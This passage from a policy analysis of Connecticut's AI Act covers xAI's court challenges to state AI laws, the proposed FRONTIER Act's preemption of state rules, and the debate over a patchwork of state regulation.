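Free speech arguments are more promising, especially against the social media warning and some of the limits on AI companions. But xAI has had little success so far in challenging state AI laws. A federal court declined to block California's law on disclosing the data used to train AI models, and xAI has appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports California in that appeal, argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give consumers accurate information about products.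 If the appeals court agrees, Connecticut could cite the decision to defend its own notices, though the decision would not bind courts there.

xAI also failed to block a Minnesota law against AI systems that create fake nude images of real people. According to Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), the court gave xAI's delay as one reason. The company had waited almost three months after the law passed and sued only days before it took effect, which suggested that it did not fear serious harm. A company that objects to Connecticut's companion rules, which begin on January 1, 2027, would face the same problem if it sued in late December.

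The Justice Department's equal protection argument against Colorado would be much weaker in Connecticut because the Act does not require anyone to prevent disparate impact and has no exemption for promoting diversity. The Act's rule on anti-bias testing only lets the state's human rights commission or a court consider tests that an employer chose to run, though the department could object that the rule encourages employers to adjust their tools by race or sex.

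### What Congress could do

Congress could displace any part of the Act by statute, within its constitutional powers, but has not done so. In 2025, the Senate rejected a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and supporters later failed to add preemption to the annual defense bill. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

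The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Members of both parties criticized it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI.

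Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. As Broadband Breakfast describes it, section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, third-party audits and incident reports. The bill would preserve laws that apply generally, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and state procurement.

Most of Connecticut's Act would probably survive that text.

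| Part of the Act | Would the FRONTIER Act displace it? |
|---|---|
| Rules for minors on companions and social media | No, because it preserves protections for minors |
| Employers' notices to applicants and disclosures about layoffs | No, because these are rules for deployers and users |
| Discrimination complaints | No, because discrimination law applies generally |
| State agencies' purchases of AI | No, because it preserves state procurement |
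| Companion rules for adults, provenance data and subscription notices | Probably not, because they fall outside the three areas |
| Pilot program for independent verification | Probably not, because developers do not have to join |
| Whistleblower protection at frontier developers | Uncertain, because it binds developers and concerns reports about risk |

The answers marked "probably" depend on how courts read the bill. A company such as OpenAI both develops a model and operates a chatbot that uses it. If courts treated every rule for such a company as a rule for developers, and read "transparency about risks" broadly, the bill could displace more of the Act.

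On November 19, Trahan published an explanation of the bill that called for "floor preemption". State AI laws that protect people better than the federal law would stand, just as Connecticut can set its minimum wage above the federal one but not below it. It is not clear who would decide whether a state law is more protective, and that could be hard to judge, as section 2 shows. For example, Connecticut's whistleblower rule covers companies that only intend to train a frontier model, but its maximum penalty is $1,000.

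The bill had not passed by the end of November. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to start again in the next, when Democrats will control the House. Democrats are more likely to accept federal minimum standards that states can exceed than a complete ban on state rules.

By early December 2026, there was no known lawsuit against Connecticut's Act and no known federal threat that named it. The Act is at less risk than Colorado's 2024 law because its sponsors dropped the duty that brought the Justice Department into court, and because two of its largest parts protect children. Some risk remains, because the order's exemption for child safety limits what the White House should ask Congress to preempt but does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

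### The patchwork argument

Technology companies object to state AI laws mainly because each state writes its own. On December 1, 2026, the trade group CCIA published a survey of the year's state AI bills. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) summarizes the group's view that differing definitions, duties and enforcement standards raise costs and create legal uncertainty. Engine makes the same argument for startups, which may have users in a dozen states but no legal department.

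The argument is reasonable, but its supporters have offered little evidence of the size of the cost. Neither the CCIA announcement nor Engine gives figures. The hiring example suggests that the cost varies widely by subject, since one notice can satisfy two states if it contains everything that either requires. Complying is harder for companion chatbots, because states disagree about which products count, when an operator should know that a user is a minor, and what a chatbot may say to minors. An operator can apply the strictest rule everywhere, but then one state's legislature decides what people in the other 49 can use.

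Large companies may mind this less than small ones. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's 2026 law on frontier models, which follows California's and New York's laws but adds yearly outside audits. According to Engine, the company described the result as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard for the whole country. Connecticut is too small to set such a standard alone, so its law is most useful to companies where it matches larger states' laws.

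Defenders of state laws reply that states can test ideas before the whole country adopts them. Companion chatbots are the best example. Only California and New York, both run by Democrats, passed laws on them in 2025. In the first half of 2026, six Democratic and eight Republican states passed similar laws, most of which built on those two. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026) presents state AI policies as evidence of what Americans want.

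Colorado's failed attempt also supports this reply. The state passed the most ambitious law, could not make it work politically, and replaced it before it applied to anyone. Other states could see these difficulties without repeating them. But because the law never took effect, it did not test whether impact assessments reduce discrimination.

The law's defenders also argue that Congress has not acted. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) describes states as filling the gap left by the lack of a comprehensive federal law. If Connecticut had waited for Congress, as Lamont once preferred, it would have no state rules on AI companions taking effect in January. This argument is strong against a federal ban on state AI laws that puts nothing in their place, but weaker against a good national standard, which would protect people in every state and let companies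 follow one set of rules.

Floor preemption would protect people in states that have not acted, but it would not settle the disagreement, because companies would still face different rules wherever a state went further. A single national rule would remove those differences, but it would also prevent states from correcting its mistakes. The case for a single rule is strongest for technical requirements such as the format of provenance data, where companies gain a lot from consistency and consumers lose little. It is weakest for companion chatbots, because nobody yet knows which protections work and different state laws could help researchers find out.
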